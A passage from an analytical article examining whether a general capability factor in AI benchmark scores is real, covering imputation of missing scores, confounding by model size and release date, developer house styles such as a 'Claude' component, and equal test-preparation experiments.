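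The two mathematics tests appear to measure unrelated things because all five models score near the ceiling of GSM8K and near the floor of the OTIS exam, which leaves little variation to correlate. A model that scores 11% on GSM8K would surely get almost nothing on the OTIS exam, and GPT-5, which scores 87% on the OTIS exam, would surely do very well on GSM8K. Including models like these would make the correlation positive.

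### Dropping rows or filling gaps

Analysts can delete every model with a missing score or fill the gaps with estimates (imputation). Either choice can change the correlations before the factor analysis begins.

Suppose two benchmarks have a true correlation of 0.80, a straight-line relationship and bell-shaped score distributions, but half of the models have no score on the second benchmark. The table shows the correlation an analyst would find if those models were a random half, and if they were the half that scored higher on the first benchmark.

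| Method | Gaps at random | Gaps for the stronger half |
|---|---|---|
| Complete cases only | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Fill with the benchmark's average | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Fill with a prediction from the other benchmark | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Fill with a prediction plus random error | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Analyzing only the models that have every score works well if the gaps are random. If strong models are dropped because they lack scores, the remaining models span a narrower range and the correlation between benchmarks falls. No model in Epoch AI's table has scores on all three mathematics benchmarks, so this method would leave none to analyze.

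Filling gaps with averages distorts the results most here. In the same table, the average GSM8K score is 49%, so GPT-5 would receive 49% on grade-school word problems. Averages like this make the two benchmarks look less alike than they are. Plain predictions make them look more alike than they are, because each filled score lies exactly on the predicted line. Adding random error of a realistic size to the predictions corrects this. Statisticians usually repeat the process many times and run the analysis on each filled table, which also shows how much the results depend on the filled values.

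Even the last method assumes that the relationship among tested models also holds for untested ones. Ceilings can break this assumption, since a straight line fitted to weak models may predict scores above 100% for strong ones. The ECI still relies on its S-shaped curve being right for the missing scores, even though it does not fill them in.

No method can fully correct for scores that developers withheld because they were bad. If testers skip GSM8K because a model's other results show that it would do well, analysts can estimate the missing score from those results. But when a developer leaves out an embarrassing result, the remaining scores make the model look better than it is. This risk applies to the ECI, which uses results reported by developers as well as Epoch AI's own tests.

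### Checks, and the case of the legacy axis

A study should report how many models, and which ones, each pair of benchmarks shares. If two benchmarks share only five old models, there is almost no evidence about whether they measure the same ability today. The study should also repeat its analysis with logits or ranks, with different clipping values, and without benchmarks where most models score near the top or bottom. If a factor appears only with raw scores, it is probably a difficulty factor.

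Researchers can test an imputation method by hiding known scores and predicting them, but they need to hide scores in the same pattern as those that are really missing. Hiding random scores tests whether the method can fill a gap between similar models. Hiding each old benchmark's scores for the newest models that took it is a much harder test, and closer to the problem in practice.

The legacy question-answering axis in the four-axis version of the ECI shows why these checks matter. Most of the eight benchmarks that define it already had scores of around 90% by mid-2024, when the last models tested on them were released. The benchmarks for the other axes include much harder and newer tests, on which models from that period would mostly score near the floor.

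Old and new tests would therefore correlate weakly among the models that took both, even if both depended on the same ability. Current models have no scores on the old tests, so the fitting procedure can give those tests a separate factor without contradicting any data in the table. That factor may reflect a real skill, such as everyday common sense, but the pattern of missing scores could have produced much the same result.

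Human groups rank above the best AI models on this axis, but no AI models were added to the comparison after 2024. The researchers who built the four-axis version left this axis out of their forecasts because the scores don't show where newer models belong on it. They propose running the old benchmarks on current models. If those models score close to 100%, the apparent human lead will probably disappear, but scores that close to the ceiling would still provide little evidence about whether the old tests measure a separate ability.

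## How much of the general factor is model size and release date?

In two of the main studies, model size or release date explains about half of the variation in models' positions on the leading factor. When analysts remove the effect of either one from the scores, the general factor weakens but does not disappear.

### How a shared trend produces a correlation

Suppose release date explains half of the variance in each of two measures, and the measures have nothing else in common. Each measure then correlates with date at √0.5, or 0.71, and the two correlate with each other at 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5. This is the product rule for loadings, with date in place of the factor. A factor analysis that uses only the scores can't distinguish a shared ability from a shared trend over time.

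If the measures have something else in common as well, their correlation is

r = ab + q√((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here a and b are the two measures' correlations with release date. The partial correlation, q, is the correlation between the two measures after subtracting from each score the part that release date predicts.

In Krakauer's data, release date explains 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores across 19 models, and the partial correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.47. The formula then gives an overall correlation of 0.76, of which 0.58 comes from date alone. After controlling for date, the two benchmarks share only 22% of their remaining variance, so the 0.76 is weaker evidence than it appears that grade-school arithmetic and graduate-level science go together.

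How much a shared trend raises correlations depends on how long a period the sample covers. Imagine that developers release models at a steady rate and that scores rise each year by one standard deviation, as measured among models released at the same time:

| Period covered | Variance explained by date | Correlation if the measures share only the trend | Correlation if contemporaries correlate at 0.4 |
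|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 1 year | 8% | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| 2 years | 25% | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 7 years (2019 to 2026) | 80% | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Variance from the trend grows with the square of the sample period's length, so a sample from 2019 to 2026 can show a correlation of 0.8 between measures that are unrelated within any one release season. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. Two measures that each followed release date that closely would correlate at about 0.77 even if they shared nothing else.

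### Model size on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Among open models, size has a similar effect. Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters, and Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of that number.

Kearns examined this question with 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The scores came from 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm, making logical deductions and tracking shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64.

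Kearns adjusted for size by fitting an S-shaped curve to each subtask, which predicted scores from the logarithm of the parameter count and included a floor for guessing. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the subtask. The parts of the subtask scores that size didn't predict had an average correlation of 0.48, about what the formula implies if size explains 31% of the variance in a typical subtask. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of total variance. The number of factors retained by parallel analysis rose from five to six.

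Hardy and colleagues studied the same leaderboard with different methods and linked about 40% of the variance in scores to model size. The effect of size on benchmark scores varied so much between benchmarks, architectures and contributors that its standard deviation was almost as large as its average. Its effect on the general factor was far more consistent, with a reliability of 0.97 compared with 0.53 for benchmark scores. Larger models therefore dependably do better on what the benchmarks share, but how much they gain on any particular benchmark is much harder to predict.

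### Is the first factor just size?

In an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, Kearns's first factor explained 72% of common variance, and model size explained 47% of the variation in models' positions on it. Kearns concluded that the factor was mostly a proxy for size, and proposed a "structured capabilities" model in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores:

fᵢₖ = wₖ ln nᵢ + uᵢₖ

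yᵢⱼ = λⱼ₁fᵢ₁ + … + λⱼ₅fᵢ₅ + eᵢⱼ

- nᵢ is the number of parameters in model i.
- fᵢₖ is its level on capability k, one of five.
- wₖ is the effect of size on that capability, and uᵢₖ is the part of the capability that size doesn't explain.
- yᵢⱼ is its score on subtask j, corrected for guessing and converted to a logit.
- λ and e are the loadings and the remainder, as in the ordinary factor model.

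The three largest factors in this model explained 41%, 36% and 14% of common variance, so no single factor dominated. Kearns took this as evidence that the earlier dominant factor was illusory. But an analysis of the same logits without model size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor had disappeared before size was added. In Zhu's data, switching to logits instead raised the first factor's share. Both changes may reflect where the method places its axes more than how the AI models differ.

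Kearns also tested prediction. For each subtask in turn, Kearns estimated the capabilities from the other 18, used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how the capabilities related to the missing subtask, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. These are the average squared errors, on the logit scale:

| Predictor | All 19 subtasks | Without the "temporal sequences" subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 0.89 |
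| Principal components | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

Structured capabilities beat principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but a single subtask accounts for about 70% of the difference in average error. The difference was not statistically significant in Kearns's test (p = 0.64), which treated the errors as two independent samples even though both methods predicted the same subtasks. A paired test gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still weak evidence that structured capabilities predict better.

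The bottom row is more informative. Predictions from size alone had more than twice the error of predictions from the principal components. If the general factor were only a stand-in for size, the two errors should have been about the same.

### Release date among frontier models

Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead of model size. Zhu took the data from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and dropped models and benchmarks with too few scores, which left 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid or agentic work, and the other eight test knowledge, scientific problems, coding, long documents and instruction following. The main analysis used the 96 configurations with complete scores, mostly frontier models.

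Zhu set three thresholds before collecting the data. The first factor had to explain more than 50% of common variance, release date had to explain at least 30% of the variation in models' scores on that factor, and date adjustment had to lower the factor's share by at least 15 percentage points. Date adjustment means fitting a straight line to predict each benchmark's scores from release date, subtracting the predictions, and repeating the factor analysis on what is left. If the first factor were only a shared trend, this would remove nearly all of it.

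The factor's 74.5% share of common variance passed the first threshold. Date passed the second, explaining 50.5% of the variation in models' scores on the factor, or 47.7% with a straight line instead of an S-shaped curve. Adjusting for date lowered the factor's share by 14.9 points, to 59.6%, which Zhu recorded as a failure. Missing by 0.1 points hardly matters, especially since Zhu had based the threshold on a misreading of Kearns's results. The uncertainty is a bigger problem, because the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop and with one more than twice as large as the estimate.

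The result also changes with the choice of rows and variables:

| Sample | Removed from the scores | Drop in the first factor's share |
|---|---|---|
| 96 configurations | date | 14.9 points |
| 89 base models, one row each | date | 24.1 points |
| 58 models with known training compute | date | 16.5 points |
| the same 58 models | date and compute | 9.3 points |

Zhu originally planned to use one row per base model in the main analysis. In that version, the share falls from 90.2% to 66.1%, which passes the threshold. But the two versions start almost 16 points apart and end less than 7 apart, so most of the larger drop comes from the higher starting point, which may reflect how the axes were placed.

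In the last row of the table, removing both compute and date lowers the general factor's share of common variance less than removing date alone, which is odd. Zhu suggests that compute and date split the variance they share, but this can't explain the smaller drop, because removing both takes out everything that removing date alone does. The share could be higher if compute mainly explained the smaller factors, or if the axes moved again. Either way, this share is an unreliable measure of how much date matters.

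The average correlation between Zhu's benchmarks, about 0.78, gives a steadier estimate. If date affects the benchmarks only through the leading factor, it explains about 37% of the variance in a typical benchmark's scores (0.78 × 0.477). Removing the effect of date would then lower the average correlation to about 0.65, and the first principal component's share of total variance from 79% to about 68%. This calculation is rough, but it agrees with Zhu's finding that parallel analysis still kept one factor after adjusting for date.

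### Has the general factor weakened over time?

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, so the component analysis used the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks. The first component explained 90% of the variance in their scores, and 77% after adjustment for release date. Krakauer reports that the adjustment lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71, but the 0.82 comes from a set of eight benchmarks. On the five core benchmarks, the 90% figure implies an average correlation of about 0.87 before the adjustment, so the true drop is larger than reported.

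Krakauer also argues that the general factor rose and then fell. On the same five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those released from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising their models, for example by training them for code, and rules out the shared trend as the cause because each period is too short for it to matter.

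The earlier period lasts 13 months, though, and the later one only six, so a steady trend would add almost five times as much variance to the earlier period. Krakauer estimates that scores on MATH rose by 34 percentage points a year, which is about 37 points over 13 months and 17 over six. Some of the fall from 92% to 77% could reflect the shorter period.

Each period also has only seven models. On four benchmarks, the average correlation fell from 0.90 among eight models to 0.73 among seven. If these were correlations for a single pair of benchmarks, their 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.53 to 0.98 and −0.05 to 0.96, respectively. Averaging several pairs narrows the intervals only a little, because all the scores come from the same few models. The period after September 2024 has just four models, too few for parallel analysis.

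When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share of variance on the four benchmarks peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. This decline is much smaller, but old models stay in the sample throughout and may hide a change among new ones. Specialisation is plausible, but we can't conclude from these data that the general factor has weakened.

### Does date adjustment remove real progress?

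One objection to date adjustment is that newer models really are better, so subtracting the trend would remove part of the ability that the general factor is supposed to measure. Zhu accepts that the removed component contains real improvement, and good evidence supports this.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, predicted the logit of a model's MMLU-Pro score from its training compute, release period and developer, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times as much compute raised the logit by 0.79. Technical progress shared by all developers between the first and last periods had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, which adds about 0.69. The training compute of the best-scoring models grew almost 5,000-fold over that time, which adds about 2.9, so later frontier models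 scored higher mostly because they were trained with more compute.

Ho and colleagues give technical progress a larger role. They estimate that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year even if training compute stayed the same, which is more than half of the total annual growth of 0.55 units. They also note that compute and algorithms have advanced so closely together that their effects are hard to separate. Both make models more capable, but the trend may also include gains from preparing for particular tests. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress had the same effect as an 11-fold increase in compute on the hardest MATH problems, and suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics.

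Shared progress over time explained only 3 to 10% of the differences between models in Mertens and colleagues' analysis, while release date explained 47 to 72% in Krakauer's. Part of the reason is that Mertens and colleagues counted compute separately. Their sample also included many small models that came out late, whereas Krakauer's consists mainly of major releases from a few companies. The leading factor probably reflects whichever influence varies most in the sample, which is likely to be size on a leaderboard of open models from tiny to huge and date in a history of flagship models.

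Adjusting for release date is still reasonable, even though the objection is right about what it removes. Spearman adjusted for age when he compared schoolchildren, without denying that older children know more. The adjusted factor shows whether a model that beats its contemporaries on one benchmark tends to beat them on others too. Someone choosing between current models needs to know this, and can't learn it from a correlation across seven years of releases.

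Neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted factor is much use for studying growth. Two measures that both rose for seven years will correlate strongly whether or not they rose for the same reason. Testing more models from the same years makes the estimated correlation more precise, but it still comes from one period in which both rose. The evidence for a shared cause would be stronger if progress in both measures sped up or stalled at the same times.

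A straight-line adjustment can also mix up these two questions. If progress on two benchmarks accelerated at the same time, the oldest and newest models would tend to score above the line on both, and those in between would score below it. The remainders would then correlate even if scores on the two benchmarks were unrelated among models of the same age. Comparing each model only with others released in the same quarter would avoid most of this problem.

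Even then, size would still be part of the general factor. Developers often release large and small versions of a model together, and leaderboards list the same model at high and low effort. The larger version usually scores higher on nearly every benchmark, which creates a general factor among models with the same release date. Kearns's adjustment removes size but leaves in any improvement over time among models of equal size. Removing both would require many models of known size, released within the same few months and tested on the same benchmarks, but few frontier developers publish their models' sizes.

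## Do shared developers and training recipes create the factors?

Shared developers and training recipes explain some of the smaller factors, and they make every factor look more certain than it is. They probably don't explain the whole general factor.

Many models in a score matrix are closely related, either because they are versions of one base model or because one company built them with the same data and methods.

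### Fewer independent models than rows

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) traced 3,360 of the 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard to their base models. One base model, Qwen2.5-14B, had 332 descendants. Such descendants often score close to their parents. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) found that, among 145 models derived from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the score of a model's direct ancestor reliably predicted its own score on the hardest benchmarks.

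Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication, and warn that it inflates precision and tilts the results towards the largest families. A simple case shows by how much. Suppose two benchmarks are unrelated, and an analyst estimates their correlation from n models in families of m. If relatives' scores correlate at ρ on each benchmark, the table is worth about

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ²)

independent models. For 100 models in ten families of ten, the formula gives these values:

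| Correlation between relatives (ρ) | Equivalent number of independent models | Standard error of the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 18 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 0.29 |

A correlation of 0.4 between the benchmarks would be four standard errors from zero if all 100 models were independent, but fewer than two if models from the same family correlated at 0.7. Adding more fine-tunes would barely help, because with ten families and that same correlation within each, even an unlimited number of models would provide only about as much information as 20 independent ones.

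Related models also tend to make the same mistakes. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) estimated how strongly two models' scores would correlate across different draws of benchmark questions. The median correlation was 0.71 within 12 families of sibling models, compared with 0.50 for models from different providers.

Yang and Chen use these correlations to study how much a developer gains by testing many variants privately and submitting only the best. Meta, for example, tested 27 variants before one Llama 4 release. Because variants resemble each other, 27 of them give a developer only as many chances of a lucky high score as 5 to 19 independent attempts would, depending on how alike the variants are.

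No single similarity figure can correct every analysis. For five fine-tunes of one small Qwen model, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but 0.46 for the average of two benchmark scores. The 0.46 rose to 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects instead of individual questions in one benchmark.

### How a house style becomes a factor

Clustering can also change the factors. Suppose two developers release equal numbers of models, and among each developer's models, all benchmark scores are unrelated and have a variance of 1. The first developer's models average one point above the overall mean on every agentic benchmark and one point below it on every mathematics benchmark. The second developer's models have the opposite profile.

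Each benchmark now has a variance of 2, half of which comes from the difference between developers. Any two agentic benchmarks correlate at 0.5, as do any two mathematics benchmarks, while an agentic and a mathematics benchmark correlate at −0.5. A single factor fits these correlations perfectly, with loadings of 0.71 on the agentic benchmarks and −0.71 on the mathematics benchmarks. This factor comes entirely from the priorities of two companies, although it looks like a trade-off between two abilities. Testing more models from the same two companies would make the estimated loadings more precise, but it wouldn't show whether a third company would face the same trade-off.

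Among real models, the pattern of benchmark scores does vary with the base model. Jin and colleagues ran a separate principal component analysis on the descendants of each of eight base models and compared the spaces spanned by the first three components. On their distance measure, where 0 means identical, five bases were within 0.03 of one another. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B were close to each other but at least 0.23 from those five, and Qwen2.5-0.5B was at least 0.28 from every other base.

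These groups don't match the developers. Meta's Llama-3-8B is in the same group as three larger Qwen models, while the smallest Qwen model is on its own, perhaps because such a small model scores near the floor on hard benchmarks. The differences still matter for prediction. Jin and colleagues hid some scores of models descended from Qwen2.5-14B and recovered the hidden scores more accurately using data from that family alone than using the whole leaderboard.

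### The "Claudiness" component

The best-known example of a developer's possible house style comes from Burnham's 2025 component analysis for Epoch AI, whose first component captured about half of the variance. Burnham used benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. If a model had been tested at several reasoning settings, he kept its highest score on each benchmark. He converted the scores to logits, then filled in missing ones using five similar models, giving the closest the most weight.

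All the weights on the first component were positive and fairly even. They ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath among the 12 benchmarks that made up 80% of the total. The second component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. These benchmarks had the largest weights on it:

| Benchmark | Main content | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | simulated office work | 0.42 |
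| OSUniverse | using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | physical reasoning from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | understanding videos | −0.35 |

Burnham first read this factor as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models highest on the factor were all from Anthropic: both 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI: GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of GPT-4o, and o4-mini.

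The OpenAI group includes both older chat models and newer reasoning models, so the developer explains the split better than release date or reasoning training does. Burnham also thinks the component fits Anthropic's focus on agentic coding.

Mathematics contributes little to this profile. A benchmark's share of a component is its squared weight. That share is 7% for FrontierMath Tier 4, and no other mathematics benchmark has one of the largest weights. The four agentic benchmarks together account for 54%.

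The method for filling in missing scores may have exaggerated the whole component. If a Claude model had no score on a computer-use benchmark and its nearest neighbours were other Claude models, the method would have used their scores to fill the gap. The Claude models would then look more alike in the table than their measured scores show.

### One ability or many separate efforts?

Burnham offers two explanations for the much larger first component. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

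Some AI systems have had narrow abilities and others broad ones. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict web text, yet they beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

Benchmark correlations can't tell these worlds apart. Suppose each ability takes entirely separate work, and a model's score on it is

sᵢⱼ = Tᵢ + Pᵢⱼ

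Here Tᵢ reflects the total resources behind model i, and Pᵢⱼ is the extra priority its developer gave ability j. If the priorities are unrelated to one another and to T, any two abilities correlate at V_T/(V_T + V_P), where V_T and V_P are the variances of T and P. If V_T is three times V_P, the correlation is 0.75, close to the typical correlation in Epoch AI's data. The equation and the correlation would be the same if T were a single underlying ability and P were skill specific to one benchmark.

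The two worlds differ in what happens when a developer trains a model for only one task. In the deep world, this training helps with other tasks only if it raises the common ability, and then it should help with nearly all of them. In the contingent world, it improves only the task the developer trained for.

Burnham treats the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic invested in agentic coding and that alone did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though he notes that training on such data could still generalise well.

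Developers can aim training at chosen tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and by default kept only the top 10% of the text. If developers do this for many benchmarks at once, scores will rise together even if the skills they measure have little in common.

Burnham suggests testing an unusual ability with a benchmark that models could not have seen, and checking whether scores correlate with the first component. But outsiders don't know which abilities are unusual for a model, because they don't know what it trained on. Benchmarks that the top models do badly on also attract more attention, so published benchmarks are a biased sample.

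The answer affects forecasts because, if shared developers and training recipes create the factors, broad progress can continue only while developers can afford to improve models in each area.

### What contributors and post-training explain

Hardy and colleagues estimated how much different sources contribute to scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They divided the variance among the benchmark, the model's architecture, its deployment type (such as pretrained only, chat or merged), its contributor, and combinations of these. The table groups their estimates by effect:

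| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences in benchmark difficulty | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment type | 1.9% |
| Combinations of the last three that affect all benchmarks alike | 12.5% |
| Combinations that affect some benchmarks more than others | 14.8% |
| Unexplained | 15.0% |

Contributors explain more of the variance in scores than architecture and deployment type combined. Excluding benchmark difficulty, which is the same for every model, the contributor accounts for about 15% of the remaining variance. When Hardy and colleagues controlled for model size, the contributor's share of the total variance fell only slightly, to 7.8%.

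Contributors differ more in their models' overall scores than in which benchmarks their models do well on. The 8.6% comes from some contributors' models scoring higher across all six benchmarks, which would strengthen a general factor. The combination of contributor and benchmark, which measures whether a contributor's models are unusually good at particular tests, explains only 3.7%.

"Contributor" is also a loose category that reflects who submitted a model, whether the model is still available, how well it is documented, and unrecorded differences in training. Hardy and colleagues warn against reading the estimates as causal.

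Hardy and colleagues' evidence on post-training, the stage after a model has learned from general text, fits a house style better. Models with the leaderboard's "chat template" flag, which they treat as a sign of instruction tuning, were 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of instruction following. These models were 1.03 units lower on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. The researchers call the MuSR factor "soft reasoning" and suggest that instruction tuning may harm it.

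Other estimates make the trade-off less clear. A separate flag for chat models, which covers methods such as training on human preferences, had effects in the opposite directions, −0.84 on instruction following and +0.52 on soft reasoning. A model with both flags would be about 0.98 higher on instruction following and 0.51 lower on soft reasoning than a model with neither. The estimated effects on MuSR were also much less consistent than those on IFEval.

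The choice of models can reverse a correlation. *BenchScope* (2026) found that all 15 correlations between the leaderboard's six benchmarks were positive across 4,576 models. But in a selection of 188 well-known models, MuSR and the hardest MATH problems had a rank correlation of −0.64, mainly because the selection has a different mix of model sizes. Among its models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.68. When size varies little, differences in post-training have more influence on the correlations, which may explain the negative correlation between these two benchmarks.

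### Comparing models with the same base

Comparing models built from the same base model is one way to test whether improving one ability improves others. Their pretraining is identical, so their differences come from what developers did afterwards. Jin and colleagues used such comparisons to look for causal links between capabilities. They assumed that each benchmark score is a weighted sum of three capabilities, with the same weights for every base model. A capability could depend on earlier ones in a chain, and the strength of each link could differ between base models. They then searched for the chain that best fitted the models built from all the bases together.

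The researchers got their best result from four base models, two Llama and two Qwen, after leaving out a fifth that fitted less well. The chain ran from general problem-solving to instruction following to advanced mathematics. The link from instruction following to mathematics was about twice as strong for the Qwen models (0.54 and 0.59) as for the Llama models (0.27 and 0.31).

Jin and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is better evidence than a pattern in a leaderboard. They fine-tuned models on instruction-following data and measured their scores before and after:

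| Base model | IFEval | Hardest MATH problems | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% | 37% → 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% | 44% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% | 45% → 43% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% | 44% → 42% |

Instruction following improved a lot in all the models, but mathematics improved only in the Qwen models. Even that gain may come from following the required answer format. Jin and colleagues caution that higher MATH scores after post-training may partly reflect better instruction following. MuSR scores barely changed, so this experiment provides little evidence of a large loss in soft reasoning.

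The first part of the chain also depends on which base models are included. When Jin and colleagues added two smaller ones, the "general" capability became a trade-off between reasoning and instruction following, but the link from instruction following to mathematics remained. In these small models, training for one ability sometimes helps another, but far less than we would expect if a single ability were behind all the scores.

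### What happens when every model prepares for the test

Developers may also prepare their models for particular benchmarks to different degrees. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task", a term that covers practice on similar material as well as leaked questions. They argue that one model family can seem better than another just because it had more practice. To correct for this, they fine-tune every model on the same task data before testing it. Most apparent cases of an ability emerging suddenly at a certain scale then disappear.

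In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the remedy to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models. They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

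| Models | First component's share before equal training | First component's share after |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 70% | 86% |
| Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

The general factor became stronger when every model was given the same test preparation, which should have weakened it if preparation had created it. In the earlier equation, preparation for all benchmarks adds to T and raises correlations, while preparation for only some of them adds to P and lowers correlations. Uneven preparation seems to have had the larger effect among these models, hiding part of what the benchmarks had in common.

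Fine-tuning itself may partly explain the result, since it may have lifted weak models' scores off the floor or taught the models the answer format. But Zhang and colleagues also have a measure that doesn't depend on fine-tuning, which is how well each base model predicted text written in 2025, after all the models were released. The ranking on this measure agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. The agreement was weaker for instruction-tuned models, at 0.51.

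*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found a similar effect with a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training data. Training models this way made their rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much more similar.

The result under equal preparation therefore counts against the idea that the general factor comes only from training for tests, but it doesn't prove the deep explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, so they did not test whether practice on one task helps with another. The common factor that remains after this training may mostly reflect the scale of pretraining, since the first component rises with pretraining compute. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and the tasks were mainly multiple-choice questions, so the result may not extend to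 frontier models or long agentic tasks.

Equal training would also change what developers gain by preparing for a benchmark. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, tuning all models before a test leads to a stable outcome in which their ranking matches their underlying quality. Current benchmarks have no such outcome. Equal training can be difficult, though, because many newer benchmarks have no training set and some commercial developers make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models.

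### Remedies in the analysis

The simplest remedy is to keep one row per base model, as Zhu did in a check on the general factor. This removes duplicate effort settings and fine-tunes, but the analyst still has to decide which row to keep. Burnham takes the highest score on each benchmark, which favours models tested at more settings and can produce a profile that no single setting has. Choosing one setting in advance avoids both problems. Neither rule removes a house style, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 would still have separate rows.

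Developer effects deal with that more directly. The analyst adds a term for each developer's usual advantage on each benchmark:

zᵢⱼ = λⱼfᵢ + hⱼ(dᵢ) + eᵢⱼ

Here dᵢ is the developer of model i, and hⱼ(dᵢ) is that developer's average advantage on benchmark j. The other terms are the same as in the ordinary factor model. In the example with two developers, subtracting each developer's average from its models' scores makes every correlation zero, so the trade-off existed only between developers.

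This also removes real differences in ability when one developer's models are better at everything. Hardy and colleagues used a milder version, in which they assumed that contributor effects come from a common distribution, so the estimated effects for contributors with few models stay closer to the average. After they controlled for contributors, size and deployment type, the models' ranking on the general factor still correlated at 0.86 with the original leaderboard ranking, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

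Repeating the analysis with each developer's models left out in turn shows how much a factor depends on any one company. Burnham's write-up does not report an analysis without the Claude models. If the contrast between agentic and visual tasks remained without them, that would mean other developers' models also differ in this way. If it disappeared, it could still be a real trade-off that only Anthropic had pushed far enough to reveal.

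Hiding all of one developer's models also tests how well the factors apply to a company with a different training recipe. This is a harder test of prediction because no other models from that developer stay in the data, and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* found that its method for predicting missing scores was unreliable for models with no close neighbour in the table.

Analysts can also calculate uncertainty by resampling whole developers instead of individual models. The intervals will often be wide because only a handful of companies have many models in a frontier score matrix, and they will narrow mainly when the matrix includes more developers.

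## Has reasoning training separated mathematics and coding from knowledge?

Reasoning training may have improved mathematics and coding more than factual knowledge, but factor analyses do not show that it made knowledge a separate ability. Knowledge was already partly separate before the first reasoning models. The clearest recent differences are between mathematics and coding, even though both should benefit from the same kind of training.

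### What reasoning training changes

A language model first learns from a very large body of text. In reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning, the developer then gives it problems whose answers a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model attempts each problem many times, and training adjusts its parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Models trained this way usually write out many intermediate steps before they answer, so they also use more computation on each question.

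Both changes help with mathematics and code. A long proof or program consists of short steps, and a model that can take more steps can find a mistake and go back to fix it. Extra steps help much less with recalling an obscure date, because the model usually can't derive a date it didn't learn from its training text.

Reasoning training could still raise scores on knowledge tests. Extra reasoning steps help a model rule out wrong options, and MMLU-Pro, which analysts often treat as a knowledge test, includes physics and engineering questions that need calculation. A higher MMLU-Pro score after reasoning training therefore doesn't show that the model recalls more facts.

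### What separation would look like

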